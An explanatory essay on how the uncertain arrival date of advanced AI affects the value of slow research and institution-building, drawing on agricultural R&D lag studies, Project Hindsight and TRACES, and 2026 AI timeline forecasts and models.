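# How the arrival date of advanced AI changes the value of long-term research and institution-building

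## Why the value of long-term work depends on when advanced AI arrives

A research field or public institution usually takes years to become useful. Researchers need training, an agency needs staff and standing, and both need money long before anyone acts on what they produce. Whoever funds this work is betting that its results will still matter when they arrive. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) complicates that bet because it could transform the economy, politics and research itself within those same years, and nobody knows exactly when.

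Suppose a funder can afford one of two grants. One would pay for a policy paper on how governments should inspect powerful AI systems. Officials could use the paper within a year. The other would start a research field on the same subject, paying for a few early researchers, doctoral students, workshops and eventually a journal. The field would be useful in about ten years. If the world then looked much like today's, the funder would only have to judge whether the field's larger effect was worth the wait.

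A project's payoff lag is the time from its start until it has had most of its effect. Here the lag is one year for the paper and ten for the field. The paper is direct work, or work on the problem itself. Founding the field is mostly capacity-building, which increases the work that other people can do later. Capacity-building tends to have the longer lag, but foundational research is direct work that can take a decade to matter, and a good fundraising campaign builds capacity within months.

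People who want to influence how AI develops often take on slow projects. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives examples such as founding an organisation, writing a book, completing a PhD and rising through the ranks of a government. He grants that quicker options would beat most of these over a three-year window, but the results of slow projects can grow over time. In 2009 Ord and the philosopher Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages people to donate part of their income, and 17 years later more than 10,000 people had joined. This example is a founder's own success, chosen in hindsight, so it shows that a slow project can achieve a lot but not how often one does.

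The remaining quantity is the arrival date, the year when AI reaches a specified level of capability or effect. It can change the value of the ten-year grant in three ways.

### How advanced AI changes the value of the ten-year grant

**AI may arrive before the work produces results.** Suppose it arrives in year six. The field's first doctoral students are finishing their theses, and governments have already written their inspection rules with whatever advice they had, perhaps including the policy paper. When Ord began *The Precipice*, his book on risks to humanity's survival, he worried that human-level AI might arrive too soon for a book to matter, but there turned out to be time. After publication he ruled out another book for the same reason, and he now thinks he gave the argument too much weight. Some of the field's people and ideas could also still be useful after AI arrives, since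 Ord claims only that transformative AI would probably disrupt plans that mature after it.

**AI may later do the same work with little human effort.** The new field might spend several years designing a legal system under which people could live alongside AI agents far more capable than any human. *Which questions can't we punt*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about which research to do now and which to leave for later, recommends postponing this work because such a system may never matter, and if it does, researchers nearer the time will have better information and AI systems to help them. If the field did the work now, its answer would come in time, but the funder would have spent years of scarce human effort on something that soon would have needed very little. She suffers that loss only if AI systems become good at this kind of research before anyone needs the answer, and somebody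 then uses them for it.

**AI may be the event that makes the work useful.** One commenter on the same post gives the example of a system for detecting dangerous biological agents and defending against them. It takes a long time to build because it needs equipment and trained staff as well as good analysis. Before AI makes biological attacks easier, the system is useful against ordinary outbreaks. Afterwards it may be many times more valuable, and a government without one cannot build it in a month, even with excellent AI advice. The field of AI governance may have had a similar history. Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe, one of its founders, about ten years before Ord's 2026 essay and not knowing what Dafoe meant by the term. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want them. Progress in AI probably created much of this demand, and people who entered the field only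 when the demand appeared would probably have been too late to meet it.

A nearer arrival date does not always favour quick work. If AI arrives in year three, the policy paper is clearly the better grant, since the field will have produced almost nothing. If it arrives in year twelve, the field will have been at full strength for two years when governments most want its help. If it arrives in year fifty, the funder might have done better to found the field later, knowing more about what it should study. A biological monitoring system is worth most if it is ready shortly before AI raises the danger, because every earlier year adds upkeep costs.

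All three effects can also act on a single project. AI systems may one day reproduce the field's published analyses for a few dollars, but they will have more trouble replacing a researcher whom officials have trusted for eight years, because trust and coalitions take time to form. A funder who expects capable AI research assistants might therefore still found the field, but focus it on training people and building relationships with governments rather than producing reports.

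The arrival date also determines the world in which the work has to be useful. Ord's essay for Forethought compares an arrival in 2028 with one in 2035. In 2028, the US president and the leading AI companies would probably be the same as now. By 2035, an investment bubble could have burst and eliminated some of those companies, China could have built a strong chip industry, and unemployment could have changed what voters want from AI regulation. A policy paper written for today's agencies and companies would be outdated by then. Researchers can change their subject as the facts change, so a funder who thinks a late arrival is likely has a reason to prefer funding the field.

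### What counts as arrival

To use any of this, the funder needs to know which event she is trying to predict. Ord uses "transformative AI" for systems capable enough to cause dramatic, civilisation-wide change. He offers several markers: AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursuing aims its makers did not intend), AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. His own forecast combines two of these, the ability to take over and the doubling of scientific and technological progress. He chose this threshold to be useful for planning, because most people would want their plans to have produced results before AI reaches it.

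The threshold has no sharp edge. Ord compares crossing it to walking up a mountain into a cloud, where everyone later agrees that they were inside but nobody can name the step at which they entered. This vagueness matters little while the threshold is far off, but it causes problems as the threshold gets close. It already does for "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), the more familiar term for AI with roughly human-level abilities across the board. In February 2026 a piece in *Nature* argued that the best existing systems already qualified. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, reserves the term for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities and still places it two to three years away, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). Because the two dates reflect different definitions, a funder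 who compared them would learn very little about how much time she has.

Forecasters have responded by defining narrower milestones. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, uses several. Two of those in the table come from its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the superhuman AI researcher comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The last column shows how each milestone applies to the funder's ten-year grant.

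| Milestone | Definition | Likely consequence for the new field |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Software and data analysis become much cheaper |
| Superhuman AI researcher | An AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI | AI may improve faster, leaving less time before later milestones |
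| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI can produce most of the field's written research |
| Transformative AI (Ord) | AI causes dramatic, civilisation-wide change | Governments and companies may already have made the decisions that the field was meant to inform |

These milestones may fall close together or years apart. In the AI Futures Project's update of August 2026, Brendan Halstead adjusted his simulations of the interval between the automated coder and top-expert-dominating AI. He gave each run a maximum interval of two years, five years, ten years or no limit, chosen with equal probability. He did this because his model leaves out the automation of hardware research, which he thinks would make intervals of five years or more quite unlikely. In a quarter of the runs, he also set a minimum of six months to allow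 for sequential steps in AI development. The simulated intervals still range from months to many years, and the length of the interval is a large part of what the funder of a project with a ten-year lag wants to know.

The effects on society would come after a further delay of uncertain length. Lifland and his co-authors now expect the superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. That milestone describes a staffing choice inside one AI company, so the date alone doesn't justify cancelling the ten-year field. Courts, ministries, hospitals and most employers would still have to change before the world approached Ord's threshold, unless automated research sped everything up enough to close the gap quickly.

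People also disagree about whether AI's measured capability carries over into ordinary work. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing far shorter tasks in real work than influential benchmarks and forecasts suggest, and that the gap is widening. The two sides are partly looking at different companies. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which he says has not released figures of the same quality, while the new forecast by Lifland and colleagues relies heavily on an outside estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. If Naam is right, a benchmark milestone could come well before its effects on jobs and institutions.

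The funder should ask which milestone would end or transform the project's usefulness. For a programme of technical AI research, that milestone may be the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, since machines could then do much of the work. For a programme on supporting displaced workers, that date matters less than the year when large numbers of people lose their jobs. Two grants that take equally long to produce results can therefore have different deadlines, even if the funder holds a single view of how fast AI will progress.

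### Where the question comes from

People concerned with risks to humanity's survival considered this question before advanced AI seemed close. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Ord discussed which kinds of work to do early and which to leave until the danger is nearer. He cited a survey that asked 174 experts for the year by which there would be an even chance of roughly human-level AI. Their median answer was 2040, which left ample time to spend a decade training people or building a movement.

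Owen Cotton-Barratt's technical report *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) considers how a community should divide its efforts between preparing for AI that arrives soon and AI that arrives later. He defined "soon" as within two decades and "later" as the five or so decades after that. Almost everyone, Cotton-Barratt wrote, thought the later period much more likely. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, addresses the more practical question of when funders should spend their money. By then, some forecasters already put AGI less than ten years away, and the money available for such work had grown quickly.

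By 2025, the meaning of "short" and "long" AI forecasts had changed. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recalled in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025) that before ChatGPT, a "short" forecast meant a real chance of extremely advanced AI within perhaps 10 or 20 years. People with "long" forecasts saw no evidence that it would come within, say, 30 years. As late as 2016, one author had needed 8,500 words to justify a probability above 10% for advanced AI by 2036. Toner found that forecasts from industry leaders and traditional sceptics now ranged from about three to twenty years. Almost all of that range falls within what Cotton-Barratt had called "soon", and a ten-year project, which once seemed quick, would now finish near the middle of the range.

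It is less clear how far the change extends beyond people who follow AI closely. According to a commenter on Toner's essay, when someone asked a room of computational physicists whether AI might soon replace them, they laughed and said it would not in their lifetimes. The commenter acknowledged that the physicists might not know the latest systems, but also that technologists might not know how hard physics is.

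The shorter forecasts have revived the old argument, and slow projects now have more at stake. Ord argues in a 2026 essay that people working on transformative AI probably undervalue work that needs five years or more. A writer who goes by Tsvi similarly argues in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* that efforts to reduce existential risk rely too heavily on plans that help only if AGI comes within ten years. Others doubt that forecasts deserve so much attention. *Enough about AI timelines*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, argues that a strong plan should not depend on every small revision to the forecasts, and that one that does is probably too fragile to pursue.

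That advice suits the post's own example, PauseAI's campaign to halt AI development, which its supporters can defend for almost any arrival date. The post concedes that other proposals depend more on the date, and starting a new research field is one of them. If the forecast moves from 2041 to 2040, a funder deciding in 2026 has little reason to change plans, but a move from 2045 to 2030 would put the expected arrival six years before the field matures in 2036 instead of nine years after.

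## How long research and institutions take to pay off

The funder's ten-year grant rested on an assumption about how long a new field takes to become useful. Economists have tried to measure such delays for research, and many of their estimates are longer than ten years. The estimates depend heavily on which effect economists measure. A finding may reach other scientists within three years but take twenty to affect a factory's output.

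### From published science to higher productivity

Adams (1990), in *Fundamental Stocks of Knowledge and Productivity Growth*, measured the delay between academic research and its effect on manufacturing productivity, meaning how much an industry produces from a given quantity of inputs. He built indicators of accumulated academic science and tested how well they explained productivity growth. Research affected an industry's productivity roughly 20 years after it appeared in the academic community. The lag was about 10 years for academic technology and about 30 years for science that reached an industry through other industries.

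Slow communication between researchers explains little of the twenty-year delay. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* (Adams, Clemmons and Stephan, 2006) used citations to scientific papers to track how ideas spread through the US economy. Between universities, and between universities and firms, the most common delay averaged three years. Between firms, it was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Most of the twenty years therefore probably passes after people in industry could have read the work, while firms look for a use for it, develop a product and put that product into production.

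A funder who wants to know whether her new field is working could easily confuse the time research takes to be cited with the time it takes to be used. After five years, she might find that other researchers often cite the field's papers. She would then know that the ideas are spreading, but not whether any government inspector uses them.

Adams also concluded that higher interest rates reduce the value of basic research relative to development, because basic research takes longer to produce returns. The chance that AI arrives before the work pays off reduces the value of slow research in much the same way.

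### How agricultural research pays off over fifty years

Farming is a good place to study long lags because US records of public spending on agricultural research go back to 1890. *The Economic Returns to U.S. Public Agricultural Research* (Alston, Andersen and colleagues, 2010) compares this spending with farm productivity in 48 states between 1949 and 2002. Over those years, farm output grew to 2.6 times its 1949 level while total inputs fell slightly.

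The team assumed that each state draws on a stock of knowledge built from its past spending:

K(t) = Σ b(k) × [R(t − k) + E(t − k)], for k = 0 to 50

Here R is spending on research, E is spending on extension (advice and teaching for farmers), and b(k) is the weight given to money spent k years earlier. The weights add up to one. To avoid estimating 51 separate weights, the team assumed that they follow a gamma distribution, a curve that rises to a single peak and then tails off:

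b(k) is proportional to (k + 1)^(δ/(1 − δ)) × λ^k

Two numbers between zero and one, δ and λ, determine the shape of this curve. The team tried 64 combinations to find the one that best explained productivity in each state, after allowing for research done elsewhere and for the weather. The best fit was δ = 0.90 and λ = 0.70, which makes the weight proportional to (k + 1)^9 × 0.7^k. The first factor grows as the years pass and the second shrinks. Their product is largest at about k = 24, so research spending has its greatest effect about 24 years later.

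Economists who study industrial research usually assume instead that knowledge is most useful in the year a firm pays for it and then loses perhaps 15% of its remaining value every year. Alston, Pardey and Ruttan (2008), in *Research Lags Revisited*, object to this model and compare research to a vineyard, which produces nothing for several years and then bears fruit for decades. The table applies both formulas to a dollar spent today, counting the year of spending as the first year.

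| Period | Share of total effect, 15% annual decline | Share of total effect, agricultural estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 years | 56% | Less than 0.1% |
| First 10 years | 80% | 0.5% |
| First 20 years | 96% | 20% |
| First 35 years | More than 99% | 82% |

If AI arrived in year ten and made all earlier research worthless, a funder would lose a fifth of the value she expected under the lag model in the first column, and almost all of it under the model in the second. The choice of lag model can therefore matter more than a moderate change in the forecast of when AI will arrive.

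The agricultural estimate is less precise than a peak at year 24 suggests. The best-fitting curves were nearly indistinguishable, and the researchers set the 50-year maximum themselves, partly to allow for "generously" long lags. They also had no suitable long-run data on private or foreign research. When they used a linear model instead of a logarithmic one, the peak moved to year 13, although the linear model fitted the data less well. Both versions still put the peak more than ten years after the spending.

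Wang, Alston and Pardey (2025), in *R&D lags in economic models*, tested the main competing models on long-run data for US agriculture. They rejected the ones economists normally use for industrial research and economic growth, and again preferred a 50-year gamma curve. This isn't fully independent confirmation, since Alston and Pardey also worked on the earlier studies. With colleagues, they also wrote *Slow Magic* (2023), which argues that many economists get the timing of research wrong. Even if they are right about farming, the lag could be shorter in other fields. Someone improving software, for example, doesn't have to wait for plants to grow or adapt them to local soils and climates.

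Research that takes decades to pay off can still earn a return high enough to attract most investors who are able to wait. Alston and colleagues calculated the effect of an extra $1,000 of research spending in 1950, counting benefits up to 2002 and discounting them at 3% a year. State research returned an average of $32 to the country for each dollar spent. The equivalent annual rate of return is less certain. The researchers put the average at 22.7% in their 2008 paper but at about 10% in their 2010 paper, partly because they had corrected a flaw in how such rates are calculated.

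### Why Hindsight and TRACES reached different conclusions

In the 1960s, two US government agencies sponsored studies of where useful technology comes from. Both studies traced finished technologies back to the research behind them, but they reached nearly opposite conclusions about basic research, which aims at understanding rather than a particular product.

*Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) is the final report of a Defense Department study of 20 recent weapons and other military systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a transport aircraft and a navigation satellite. Teams of specialists looked in each system for science or technology that its predecessor had lacked. They then traced each advance back to "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work that tested it. They identified 710 events and found little use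 of recent basic research that had no assigned problem to solve.

The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, commissioned the other study in response. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), known as TRACES, covered five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the video tape recorder, magnetic ferrites (materials used in computer memory) and matrix isolation (a chemistry technique). About 70% of the events it traced were research with no practical aim, and these events were most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

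Much of the disagreement comes from how far back each study looked. Hindsight counted only work done after the Second World War, a window of about 20 years. TRACES looked back about 50 years and followed some lines of research to the 1850s. If engineers had completed a device in 1963 using physics from the 1930s and engineering from the 1950s, Hindsight would have recorded only the engineering. TRACES would have recorded both, and might have found more events in the physics.

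Comparing each system with its predecessor also undercounted the contribution of older science. If a missile from 1950 and its replacement from 1960 relied on the same theory of electronics, the theory didn't count as an advance, however much both missiles needed it. Hindsight therefore measured what recent research had added to each system, not everything the system depended on.

Hindsight's 20-year window was reasonable, because events in its timelines become much scarcer well before that limit. If older research had been just out of view, one might have expected the number of events to rise towards the edge. But both studies could be right if basic research and engineering come in separate waves. The wave of basic research in TRACES peaked at or beyond the edge of Hindsight's window, so a quiet period inside the window can't rule out an earlier wave. The studies also differed in what they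 examined, since Hindsight covered military systems and TRACES covered only five innovations, selected for their importance.

TRACES concluded that important innovations depend on basic research, but it also found that this research tended to come 20 to 30 years before them. A funder in 2026 who expects advanced AI within 20 years is looking ahead about as far as Hindsight looked back. Basic research that she funds now would mostly pay off after that period, unless the lag has become shorter since the 1960s.

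Work on an assigned problem looks better than undirected research over such a period. Hindsight found that basic research directed at a specific problem reached military systems after about nine years, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. More than 85% of the technological events happened after a group working on an application had defined the problem. Industry and other federal agencies paid for about 40% of the relevant research, but 95% of the knowledge that the military used came from work the Defense Department supported. The department presented this as evidence that its programmes met its needs. Its scientists may also have had better access to weapons designers, which would help their work get used whatever its quality.

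The department didn't conclude that it should stop funding basic science. In the report's preface, the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering wrote that the study had not examined the role of basic science, and that basic researchers educate the people who later invent and use new technology. A count of events wouldn't include this training, which could be a large part of the value of the funder's new field.

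### How much a funder can know in advance

Hindsight and TRACES both started from technologies that had succeeded. A funder has to choose projects before she knows which will succeed, and she can learn little from the history of a successful project about similar ones that led nowhere.

Wheat breeding shows how hard it can be to predict which research will pay off. In the 1940s, a US government scientist named S. C. Salmon brought home seed of a short Japanese wheat called Norin 10. Wheat with short stalks can carry heavier heads of grain without falling over. Orville Vogel, a breeder in Washington State, crossed Norin 10 with a local variety, and researchers in Mexico later built on this cross to breed the varieties that, according to Alston and colleagues, fuelled the Green Revolution, the rapid growth of harvests in poorer countries. Someone assessing Salmon's seed collection at the time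 could have seen that short wheat might be useful, but could hardly have predicted that one sample would matter so much.

Other payoffs took even longer. Pioneer 2375, a variety released in 1989, was the second most popular wheat in the United States by the mid-1990s. Its recorded family tree has 133 entries, and more than half of its genetic material came from outside the United States. Breeders had developed or discovered 31 of those entries before 1920, when they could not have foreseen that their work would contribute to Pioneer 2375.

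Funders can see some of what determines the payoff in advance. In the study of farm research by Alston and colleagues, the benefit to a state from its own research ranged from about $2 to $58 per dollar, and states with small or shrinking farm sectors generally had the lowest returns. A discovery that raises yields by 1% is worth more where farmers grow more, and a funder can check the size of the harvest before paying for the research. Similarly, a funder of AI inspection can estimate how many governments are likely to need inspectors better than she can guess which doctoral thesis will be most useful.

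If a few projects produce most of the value, the funder should care most about how long those few take. Alston and colleagues suggest that the more fundamental research, which leads to the most valuable innovations, may have significantly longer lags than ordinary crop breeding. If so, a programme could produce half its results within ten years and still have most of its value to come. This is a judgement they don't measure, but it is a reason to be careful with average lags that count every project equally.

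A slow project can also be worth the wait if it is much better than the alternatives. Ord notes in his essay for Forethought that a person's best option is often several times better than the second best. An advantage that large can outweigh a substantial risk of finishing too late. But a funder has to recognise the advantage beforehand, and slow research gives her the least feedback on whether she has judged it correctly.

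### How long books, fields and institutions take

The evidence on organisations and fields is mostly individual histories. These are harder to generalise from than the productivity studies, but they show how the time is spent.

Ord, writing for Forethought, estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact. The author has to plan it, find a publisher, write it and wait for publication, and the book then needs another year or more to influence enough readers. An author who wrote twice as fast would still have to wait for the publisher and the readers.

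Giving What We Can has a less definite lag, because its membership built up over 17 years. Ord estimates that founding it had thousands of times the impact of giving alone. That figure depends on how much members would have donated anyway, which can't be worked out from the number of members. Much of an organisation's growth can come late. If its membership doubles every three years, an event that stopped its growth in year 14 would leave it with half the members it would otherwise have had in year 17, even though more than four-fifths of that time had passed.

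AI governance took about ten years to become an established field. That is close to the lag in the funder's example, but the two periods are measured to different end points. Demand from governments doesn't show whether the field's advice has made AI safer, and it could take several more years to find out. Fields that depend on doctoral students also face a delay because the first students must finish their training before they can supervise others.

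US agricultural research offers a much longer record of a public institution. Congress created the Department of Agriculture in 1862, and the department published its first research bulletin that year. By 1889 the federal and state governments were spending $1.12 million a year on farm research, and the department's budget grew by more than 700% between 1897 and 1913. Yet Alston and colleagues report that corn yields grew by only 0.01% a year from 1866 to 1935, compared with 3% a year from 1936 to 2005.

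The institution was still useful during those seventy years. Pests and plant diseases evolve, and farmers were moving into regions with different climates, so yields might have fallen without new varieties. Economists who looked only at average yields would have missed this part of the benefit. The benefits of an institution that prevents AI accidents would be hard to see for the same reason, because years in which it prevented an accident would look like ordinary years.

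### Which parts of the delay can become shorter

A payoff lag includes the time spent thinking, experimenting, building, training people and persuading others to accept the result. Alston and colleagues break down the lag for a new crop variety. Researchers spend several years crossing plants and testing the offspring, then several more refining the best ones and growing enough seed to sell. Together, these stages take 5 to 10 years or longer. Farmers often need another 5 to 10 years to hear about the variety, try it on their own land and switch to it. Benefits tend to peak 15 to 25 years after the work begins.

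Hybrid corn took even longer. Donald Jones proposed a practical way of producing it in 1918, building on experiments from a decade earlier. At least 20 years passed from the start of that applied work before farmers planted it on a significant scale. Its share of the corn crop stopped rising after about 40 years, half of them after it was already on sale.

People have shortened some of these stages before. Norman Borlaug, who bred wheat in Mexico from the 1940s, could make only one round of crosses per growing season. He began planting in the north-western lowlands in November, harvesting in May and immediately replanting the seed on a cool plateau 2,650 metres above sea level. This gave him two generations a year and cut the time needed to develop and release a variety from about ten years to about five. The varieties also turned out to suit a wide range of conditions, because the plants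 had to grow well in two very different climates.

Borlaug succeeded because he shortened the wait between harvests, which was holding up everything else. Analysing his results in an hour instead of a month would still have left him waiting for the next harvest. And if farmers took ten years to adopt a new variety, the five years he saved would have cut the whole lag from 20 years to 15. That is a valuable gain, but it is only a quarter of the total, whereas he halved the time spent on breeding.

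An AI system that reads papers, suggests experiments and analyses results can shorten the thinking stage of research, and can also reduce the number of experiments if its suggestions are good. It saves less time on experiments that cannot be sped up. In drug development, for example, even if a system designed a promising molecule in a week, researchers would still have to run clinical trials and wait to see how patients fare. To find out whether AI has shortened the lag, they would have to compare the time from the start of a project to patients' use of the drug, since faster design could leave more molecules waiting for trials.

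Better communications and education have helped farmers adopt new methods sooner, so information can shorten the wait for acceptance when ignorance is the main cause of delay. But regulatory approval adds several years to the development of genetically engineered crops, and consumer opposition dramatically slowed the spread of pasteurised milk and irradiated food. Alston and colleagues note that regulation sometimes reinforces such opposition. An AI system could help a company prepare its safety evidence sooner, but earlier evidence may not persuade people who distrust the company or the technology.

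AI could speed up some parts of the funder's field more than others. Much research on AI inspection involves software and documents, so with better AI tools, work she had expected to take years might take months. Governments would still have to agree on who may inspect whom, pass laws and hire inspectors. If those steps account for six of her ten years, the lag would still be six years even if the research were instant. She could shorten it further by involving officials from the start, so that they begin negotiating while the research is under way.

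## Forecasting when advanced AI will arrive

The funder needs an arrival date to compare with her field's ten-year lag, but in 2026 forecasters gave dates more than twenty years apart. The research group AI Impacts surveys AI researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) questions a standing panel of experts, and its latest results are in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast, and the AI Futures Project models how AI could speed up its own development. Every date below except the first is a median, the year by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not.

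| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, if nobody deliberately slows development by much | Probably 2027 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI": one system passes tests that include conversation, school mathematics and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "General AI": harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
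| Ord, for Forethought | March 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 |
| AI Impacts | Published 2026 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2042 |
| FRI's experts | April–May 2026 | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

Different definitions explain some of this spread. For example, an AI company could rely entirely on AI researchers while machines were still worse than people at plumbing. But FRI's definition excludes physical work and is close to what the AI Futures Project calls top-expert-dominating AI. Lifland and colleagues put the chance of reaching that milestone before 2028 at between 35% and 65%, depending on the author. They therefore disagree with FRI's experts about the technology itself.

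FRI's median date of 2050 also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly 40% (half of 80%), so a funder who read 2050 as an even chance would expect AGI slightly sooner than these experts do.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts surveys researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Some respondents name the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a milestone being reached, and others give their probabilities for particular years. The survey team fits a curve to each person's answers and averages the curves.

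Researchers' forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey in which the combined median was 2047 for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for when they could fully automate every occupation. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption, and occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also be able to do every job. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents didn't have a settled date in mind.

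AI researchers know a lot about how current systems work, but most have no training in forecasting. Their forecasts also change quickly. Ord notes in his essay for Forethought that their timelines became about 30% shorter between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Even then, the combined 80% intervals (from the year by which they saw a 10% chance of arrival to the year by which they saw a 90% chance) ran from a few years away to centuries away.

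Over a longer period, the median date in expert surveys has changed little. The survey that Ord cited in 2014 had a median of 2040, and the AI Impacts survey published in 2026 has a median of 2042, though the two surveys differ in their respondents and definitions. The time remaining has still fallen from 26 years to 16, because twelve years have passed and the median has moved only two years later.

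### Panels and forecasting platforms

FRI compares its experts with "superforecasters", people who have an unusually good record on shorter-range questions. The superforecasters' median for the same milestone is 2047, only three years earlier than the experts'. Metaculus combines the forecasts of everyone who answers a question, and forecasters can update their answers at any time. The combined forecast can therefore change within days of a new AI system's release, whereas a survey takes months to run and publish.

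Forecasting platforms work best on questions like elections, where forecasters regularly find out soon afterwards whether they were right and can learn from it. Someone who predicted in 2020 that AGI would arrive in 2040 still has no such feedback, and a good record on elections may not carry over to AGI.

The Metaculus forecast for AGI has been unstable. According to a graph that Ord reproduces from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, the average time remaining fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. The passage of time accounts for only five years of that drop, and forecasters removed the other 40 by changing their minds. The forecast date for weakly general AI has since moved later again. The milestone may still be getting closer, because a date that slips by six months every year also gets six months nearer.

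AI systems may soon make better forecasts than people. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post based partly on conversations with FRI staff, reports that specialised AI forecasters already match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. AI did significantly worse when FRI tested it about a year earlier on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. How much an international agreement would delay advanced AI is also a conditional question, and nobody will be able to check the answer for years.

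### Extrapolating the length of tasks that AI can do

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then give the same tasks to an AI system. From the results, they estimate the system's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes with a 50% success rate.

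METR first found that the horizon doubled about every seven months. In January, METR (2026) published a revised series with more tasks, in which the horizon had grown about twice as fast since 2024. METR said the revised figures mostly fell within its earlier margins of error. It also expected to change its methods again to keep measuring such rapid growth, because a test can't measure how well a system does tasks much longer than any it contains.

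To turn this trend into an arrival date, a forecaster has to choose the horizon that corresponds to the milestone. Suppose today's best system has a horizon of 10 hours, and AI could replace a company's programmers once it reached 2,000 hours, about one working year. The horizon would have to double 7.6 times, which would take about four and a half years at seven months per doubling, or just over two years at three and a half months. Raising the requirement to three working years would add between five and eleven months, so the doubling time matters more here than the requirement.

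The calculation assumes that the doubling time stays constant. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the total time for an unlimited number of doublings would be finite:

d + 0.9d + 0.81d + … = 10d

Here d is the length of the first doubling. If it took three and a half months, the horizon would become infinite after 35 months. An infinite horizon makes sense on this measure because a system that could do any task a person can, however long, would have no finite horizon. Forecasters who accept the same past data can therefore reach very different dates. This is one reason Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, said the method has "huge weaknesses". They also weren't sure that any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder.

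Past data can help to choose between curves. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to part of the record on four measures of AI capability, then checked how well each curve predicted the data left out. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A curve that predicts well over the period for which there is data could still fail once companies run short of chips, or once AI starts doing much of the research.

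### Modelling how AI speeds up its own development

The AI Futures Project's August update relied less on task length and more on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 2 means that they work twice as fast. In the simplest version of the model, the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at regular intervals:

t = d × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]

Here t is the time until AI becomes an automated coder, u is the uplift today, U is the uplift an automated coder would provide, and d is the doubling time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, gave median estimates of 2 for u, 20 for U and five months for d. The table applies the formula to these estimates, counting from August 2026, and then varies one estimate at a time.

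| Assumption | Months to automated coder | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.04, roughly his lower bound | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Automated coder requires an uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The most uncertain number is today's uplift. METR estimated it at 1.04 to 1.2 in one study, but thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic employees surveyed in April 2026 gave an average estimate of 4. An earlier survey gave 1.25, and the AI Futures Project used the rise between the two to help estimate the doubling time. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the earlier one is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean. Employees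 may also overestimate how much AI helps them, although a constant bias would distort the trend in uplift less than the estimate of its current level.

The full model adds the effects of computing power, human researchers and the automation of research. The project also extrapolated company revenue, and found that uplift, revenue and task length all gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be slightly more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledged that their existing views might have subconsciously biased them. Lifland had also seen the results of the simple uplift model before choosing his own inputs. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be.

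The model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead judged this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Lifland also moved his forecast later to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. Within three months, new evidence surprised them by pointing to an earlier arrival.

### How the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts

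Lifland's forecasts for top-expert-dominating AI show how much one well-informed person can change their predicted date within two years, even when the definition stays nearly the same.

| Date of forecast | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2031 | Early models gave 2027 or 2028 for superhuman coding, and he allowed for their possible errors |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools slowed some programmers down |
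| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from a new model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2033 | Faster growth in task length and better coding systems |
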